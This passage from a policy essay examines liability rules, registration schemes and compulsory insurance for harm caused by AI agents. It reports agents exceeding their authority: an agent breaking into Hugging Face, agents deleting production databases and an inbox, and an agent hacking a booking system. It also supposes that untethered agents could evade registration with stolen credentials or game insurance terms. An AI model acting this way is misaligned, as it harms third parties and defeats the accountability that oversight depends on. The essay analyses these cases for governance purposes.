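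The bill would limit developers' liability in two ways. According to the Rhode Island General Assembly's summary, only non-users could claim, and a developer could avoid liability by showing that its system met the standard of care for a human doing the same task. If someone had mislabelled the valves and a careful engineer would have opened the same one, the developer would owe nothing. The bill would thus leave the shop in roughly the same position as if a human employee had operated the valves, except that the developer would pay instead of the employer.

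TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill. Gilrein (2025), testifying for the group, objected that the bill did not define a "user", so developers might be liable for models that third parties had built from theirs. Gilrein asked the House committee to hold the bill for further study, and the committee recommended this on 11 February 2025. FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025) records no votes on the bill.

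Legislators tried again in February 2026 with *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (LegiPlex, 2026). A committee held a similar bill for further study on 26 March (BillTrack50, 2026). That bill includes a defence for a "capabilities failure", where the AI did not perform as expected but did not act negligently or intentionally. A developer could try to use this defence for the flood by arguing that its model was not good enough at reading pressure gauges. If courts readily accepted this argument, they would reopen much of the gap that the bill is meant to close.

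### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). OpenAI later disclosed breaches of several other services. The data known to have been taken, answers to a test of hacking ability, was fairly harmless.

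OpenAI both built and deployed the model, so there was no question of which company to blame. The week's delay would also help Hugging Face argue that OpenAI supervised its agent carelessly. A claim under the federal computer-fraud statute would be harder because the statute requires intentional access, a problem that Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* also raises. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes treating the hack as OpenAI's own act and asking whether the AI had the necessary intent, even if nobody at the company did.

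Porcaro would use the existing rule for ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. This goes further than the Rhode Island bill, since the victim would not have to show that the AI behaved wrongfully. The rule fits Porcaro's view that no precaution can fully remove the risk that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure. But under the usual American test, the activity must threaten physical harm and must not be in common use. Hugging Face suffered a data breach, which is not physical harm, and AI is very widely used. To apply the rule, a court would have to extend it beyond physical harm and define the activity narrowly, perhaps as developing models that can break into other companies' systems.

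Since the stolen data was fairly harmless, damages based on Hugging Face's losses might do little to deter a worse intrusion. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would add punitive damages for near misses. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which no company could pay for. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

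Weil acknowledges that courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that are large multiples of the actual loss. Here the multiple is 200. A legislature could drop the malice or recklessness requirement, but the limit on multiples comes from the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution, which a statute can't override. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury can at least examine a system that has already failed.

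Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds the model and somebody else uses it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a user's agent that allegedly hacked a fitness-class booking system. Under the forum post's rule, the user would be liable for the hack as if they had committed it. That is harsh on somebody who may only have asked an assistant to make a booking. The Rhode Island approach seems better in this case because it would shift liability from an innocent user to the developer. Lior's rule is easier to defend when applied to a business that profits from running AI agents.

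### Would strict liability stop useful AI?

Gilrein warned that the Rhode Island bill would end the open release of large models and derail investment in the state. An article in Lawfare makes the economic case more carefully. Some benefits of AI, such as fewer road accidents, go to people who neither develop nor use it, so a developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may abandon a useful product.

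Suppose that each year an AI agent earns its developer $1,500 after costs, causes $2,000 of harm and brings $3,000 of benefit to people who pay nothing for it. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $500 a year and so would withdraw the agent, although society would be $2,500 a year better off with it.

Weil replied in 2024 that governments should subsidise such benefits directly, as Congress already does with billions of dollars, because excusing developers from paying for harm is a badly targeted subsidy. Developers can also often reduce the harm without losing much of the benefit, and strict liability rewards them for finding new ways to do so, whereas negligence rewards them only for following established practice. This is a good answer for a company that sells access to its model, because it can raise the price to cover the risk. It is weaker for a developer that gives its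 model away, since the model brings in no sales revenue to cover damages.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a separate objection on behalf of potential victims. Wider liability makes it more expensive to compensate injuries through insurance, and Geistfeld argues this extra cost could outweigh the gain in safety.

Others doubt that AI needs special treatment. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, criticises scholars who assume that ordinary ideas of causation fail when AI is opaque and unpredictable. Human decisions are imperfect too, and courts deal with them every day. Comparing AI decisions with human ones should help victims prove causation, but it does not make a careful deployer liable.

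### Existing law or new rules?

The Trump administration has said that it prefers liability to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both think existing liability law would work better. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new AI task force warned developers to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not say what would happen otherwise.

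This policy can work only as well as the law it relies on. Eastland's legal experts doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough, and few precedents settle whether the developer or the user should pay. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues for changing the law to make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Several senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

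Courts may get more guidance from the American Law Institute, which announced a project on AI liability in 2024. Mark Geistfeld, one of the two law professors leading it, said then that there were too few decided cases to restate, so the Institute is drafting principles based on the common law. The project covers bodily injury and property damage, according to the Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, and leaves defamation to a separate project. The AI liability project would therefore deal with the flooded shop, but probably not with the intrusion into Hugging Face.

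The other leader is Ketan Ramakrishnan, a co-author of *Law-Following AI*. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for holding model developers liable. Geistfeld is also sceptical of strict liability, so the principles may well keep carelessness as the main basis for liability. The shop would then still have no claim against a careful firm or a careful developer.

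## Can compulsory insurance pay when nobody else can?

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes someone else. If a careful firm owes the shop nothing for the flood, the firm's insurer owes the shop nothing either, and a law that only required the firm to carry insurance would not change that. Insurance can help when a defendant is liable but can't pay, such as the contractor with $50,000.

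To make insurance compulsory, a legislature has to decide who must buy the policy, when the insurer must pay and how much cover is enough. For cars the answers are fairly easy. The owner buys the policy, the insurer pays when the driver is liable for an accident, and state law sets the minimum cover. For an AI agent, the buyer could be the developer or the deployer, and when the insurer must pay depends on liability rules that courts haven't settled. The law would also have to limit what insurers may exclude, or a firm could comply by buying a policy that excludes AI.

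A no-fault compensation fund can pay even when nobody is liable. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s. Claimants have to show that a vaccine caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless, and a tax on each dose pays for the awards. A similar fund for AI could give the shop its $400,000 without anyone deciding whether an AI agent can commit a tort. But if every deployer paid the same tax, no deployer would save money by installing a leak sensor.

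### Why a firm with little to lose won't insure itself

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and the law makes the company liable however careful it was. The expected cost is $100,000 a year. A precaution that halves the risk would prevent $50,000 of expected harm a year, so it would be worth taking at a cost of $30,000 a year.

But the company has only $1 million in assets and can't lose more than that. Its own expected payout is $10,000 a year without the precaution and $5,000 with it, so it won't spend $30,000 to save $5,000. The economist Steven Shavell formalised this problem decades ago, as Pearson notes in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay written with the economist Tyler Cowen. Pearson compares it to telling a ten-year-old that a mistake will cost $10 million, which may have no more effect than saying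 $10,000.

Full insurance restores the incentive to take the precaution. Ignoring overheads and profit, an insurer that had to pay the whole $10 million would charge $100,000 a year without the precaution and $50,000 with it. The company would then save $50,000 in premiums by spending $30,000 on the precaution.

The company would still not buy the policy voluntarily. The premium and the precaution together cost $80,000 a year, while an uninsured company expects to pay $10,000. The policy mostly protects other people, which is the main argument for making it compulsory.

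The amount of cover the law requires also matters. If it were only $3 million, the precaution would reduce the premium by $15,000 and the company's own expected loss by $5,000. The total saving of $20,000 would still be less than the cost of the precaution. The required cover would have to exceed $5 million for the precaution to save the company more than it costs.

All of this assumes that the insurer can see whether the company has taken the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge everyone the same premium, and the company saves $30,000 by doing nothing. The company may become more careless, since the insurer now bears the loss that used to fall on the company's own $1 million. Insurers call this moral hazard. Checking whether somebody reviews an AI agent's permissions every week is harder than inspecting a sensor on a pipe.

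The flood is one of the easier cases for compulsory insurance. An A-corp, a company run by AI agents, could take over the valves with $50,000 in the bank and a $400,000 liability policy. If it carelessly opened the wrong valve, the shop would collect everything it was owed. The $1,000 sensor would cut the premium by about $2,000, so the A-corp would have a reason to install it.

### Who would buy the policy?

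*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct proposal. It would require insurance for AI agents and for AI-related cyber risks, alongside strict liability for some of the harm. The companies that develop or deploy the systems would buy the policies, which would guarantee victims a minimum amount of compensation, as car insurance does.

Weil and colleagues think the case for compulsory insurance is getting weaker for cars. As driving becomes automated, liability should move from drivers to manufacturers, which can pay a steady stream of claims out of revenue. AI agents are different because many AI developers are venture-funded startups that might be unable to pay a large award, the losses could be enormous, and more capable agents may cause more harm rather than less. The argument is reasonable, but an insurer's research arm funded the report,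 and three of its seven authors worked for that insurer's group, which stood to sell the policies.

An insurance mandate on developers and deployers works only if someone can identify them. According to Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center sorts AI agents into three groups by who builds and deploys them. In the first, one firm does both, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face intrusion. In the second, the developer and deployer are separate but known, as in the flood. In the third, nobody can identify either.

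Rajagopalan tests agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability against all these situations. When there is no identifiable developer or deployer, all five fail because there is nobody to hold responsible. Making the AI agent a legal person would give the victim a defendant, but no assets to collect and no way to stop the agent.

Rajagopalan's alternative borrows from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, lifecycle traceability and suspension. Registration records who is responsible for an AI agent, and identification requires the agent to disclose its registered identifier whenever it acts, so that a court can trace the act. Before the agent may hold a wallet or execute transactions, the responsible party must show financial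 backing proportionate to what the agent is allowed to do. That party, a human or a company that humans own, would therefore buy the policy or put up the money.

People harmed by an AI agent would depend more on financial backing than people harmed by a ship do. Courts can arrest a ship and sell it to compensate victims, even if the owner is insolvent or unknown. Selling a copy of an AI agent would raise very little if anyone could download the same model.

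Deployers also need a reason to register their AI agents. Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, proposes a registration framework for AI agents in *Agents, Inc*. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes it, basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record the agent's function, its responsible deployer, the data it can access and how autonomous it is, and would give the deployer legal protections in return. If those protections limited what the deployer owed, the state would need to require insurance or capital in exchange, or registration would shift losses to victims.

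### Agents that nobody controls

Pearson starts with the agents that registration might miss. An agent is "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. Its creator may be dead, may be in North Korea, or may have released it on purpose. The agent may also belong to a shell company with no money, or be the last in a long chain of agents created by other agents.

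The essay explores whether such agents should have to hold capital, without recommending it. An agent would post money as a condition of registration and lose that money if it caused harm. Even if the law allowed AI agents to own money, an agent would have to earn or borrow this capital before it was registered.

It is also not obvious how much capital to require. A low requirement wouldn't cover serious harm, but a high one would push activity elsewhere, just as an 80 per cent capital requirement for banks would send borrowers to less regulated lenders. Pearson therefore considers insurance instead. Drivers, for example, aren't expected to keep enough cash to pay for a five-car pile-up. The AI agent would buy its own policy, and might have to do so before it could rent computing capacity.

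Premiums make drivers more careful partly because a bad record follows them to the next insurer. But an AI agent might abandon its registered identity after a claim and return as a new customer with a clean record. A capable agent might also study its policy and cause only harm that the insurer doesn't have to pay for, leaving the victim with nothing.

Nobody can directly make an untethered agent buy insurance. Broughel explains in *operation chokepoint for ai agents* that the duty would in practice fall on the companies the agent needs, such as computing providers and payment firms, which would be liable if they dealt with an unregistered agent. Rajagopalan compares such an agent, which compliant providers may refuse to serve, to a stateless vessel.

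Pearson concedes that an AI agent could get round the scheme with private hardware, stolen credentials or a human front, so it would mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with". Broughel replies that people also get round the rules that require banks to know their customers, by opening accounts with false identities, but governments judge those rules by whether they improve behaviour overall.

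That reply is fair as a defence of regulation, but it doesn't help someone an unregistered agent has already harmed. Car insurance leaves the same gap when a driver is uninsured or flees the scene. In Britain, insurers pay a levy to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates the victims of such drivers. An equivalent for AI would need a source of money and a rule for deciding which losses an AI agent had caused. Broughel suggests a small fee on AI agents' transactions, collected from computing and payment companies, to discourage abuse on a huge scale. The same fee could also pay for compensation.

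### What insurers will cover in 2026

An insurance mandate would be useless if nobody sold the policies. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses by default because they didn't mention AI. That began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, as Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*. Most American general liability insurers build their policies on the standard forms this office drafts.

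Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of these exclusions. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, so it could apply to the coding agent's attack on the software maintainer. The narrowest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the insurance on a company's products and completed work, which matters more to developers.

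The firm with the valves could lose its cover because of CG 40 47. The form defines generative AI as a model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. A language model running a cooling system fits that definition, even though the damage came from water and not from anything the model wrote. Lyons expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach.

Jergler reports that lawyers have seen more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use these forms. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies. But the market is divided. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still did not address AI.

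Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE, for example, still covers an ordinary cyber incident if AI caused it. But most cyber policies are written for security breaches, and an AI agent can do great damage with access that its owner deliberately gave it. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) opens with an incident from April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company.

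Other companies, including Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell cover specifically for AI, against risks such as false outputs, poor performance and infringement of intellectual property. In November, Cowbell launched a separate liability policy for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

Some newer companies are trying to solve the problem of observing what precautions customers take. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block bad decisions and put its own money behind the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Another, AIUC, has raised $40 million to combine insurance with a security and reliability standard for AI agents. While insurance is voluntary, companies can deploy an agent that nobody will insure,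 although Neely (2026) concludes in *AIUC $40m* that they can't. Most companies haven't bought a policy specifically for AI, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company helps insurers price AI risk, in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026).

The limits of these policies matter as much as their wording. According to Neely, AIUC's premise is that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage. A policy with a $1 million limit would cover 0.5% of that.

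Insurers normally set premiums from years of past claims, but they have few claims for AI agents. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li points out that AI agents also leave thin records of what they did, and that the same agent can behave differently in the same situation. After an agent deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. If an insurer can't tell whether the annual chance of a $10 million loss is 1 or 3 per cent, the right premium could be $100,000 or $300,000. Waiting for more claims may not help, because a developer can replace the model before the claims record is long enough to be useful.

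### When every copy makes the same mistake

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies like the one with $1 million in assets, and each pays $100,000 a year in premiums. The insurer collects $100 million and expects about ten claims of $10 million each, which the premiums would just cover. If the losses are independent, twenty claims in one year would be very unusual.

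Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the 1 per cent risk comes from a flaw in that model. In 99 years out of 100 there are no claims, but in the other year all 1,000 companies claim and the insurer owes $10 billion. The average annual loss is the same as before, but the insurer needs a hundred times its annual premiums to pay those claims.

Real losses would fall between these extremes, because companies give their AI agents different tasks and permissions. But the danger is serious enough that some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one model or platform causes losses at many organisations, according to Claims Journal. Such an exclusion would protect the insurer but leave victims without cover in the worst year. A mandate could forbid the exclusion, but insurers might then refuse to sell the policies.

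American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and, after a major accident, contribute to a shared pool. Federal law caps their total liability. A pool of AI developers could spread a large loss in the same way, but it would work less well than the nuclear one if a few developers supplied most of the models, because the developer whose model failed might also be one of the main contributors.

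Some losses would exceed any policy or pool. For these, Weil and colleagues would use punitive damages for near misses, which Weil has also proposed elsewhere. In their example, a victim who suffered $50,000 of damage would receive another $50 million. Part of that money could instead go to a fund for reducing such risks. The remedy would apply only to losses too large for insurers to cover, so insurers would help to decide where it begins.

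Such large multiples face a constitutional objection. They also bring back the problem insurance was supposed to solve, because a startup with $1 million can't pay $50 million, and states such as California and New York generally don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages. A legislature could change that rule for near misses. Otherwise, the threat would mainly deter large developers, which have the most to lose.

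### Could small firms afford it?

A $100,000 premium would be a heavy burden for a company with $1 million in assets. Weil and colleagues reply that strict liability without insurance would be worse for small developers, because many would leave the market for fear of bankruptcy. Insurance lets them exchange a small chance of ruin for a regular payment. This answers the objection for companies that worry about large claims, but a company with few assets may prefer to stay uninsured and let its victims bear the risk.

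Small firms can also reasonably complain that early premiums won't be accurate. An insurer that can't tell a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent risk will tend to charge for the higher one, so careful small firms will pay more than their own risk justifies.

Rajagopalan's rule that backing should match what the AI agent is permitted to do would reduce this burden. An assistant that only drafts emails for a person to approve might need no compulsory cover, while one that controls a building's valves might need enough to replace the stock downstairs. Weil and colleagues would let large companies show that they can pay from their own funds instead of buying insurance. A small firm could also lower its premium by giving its AI agent fewer permissions, which an insurer can check more easily than most other precautions.
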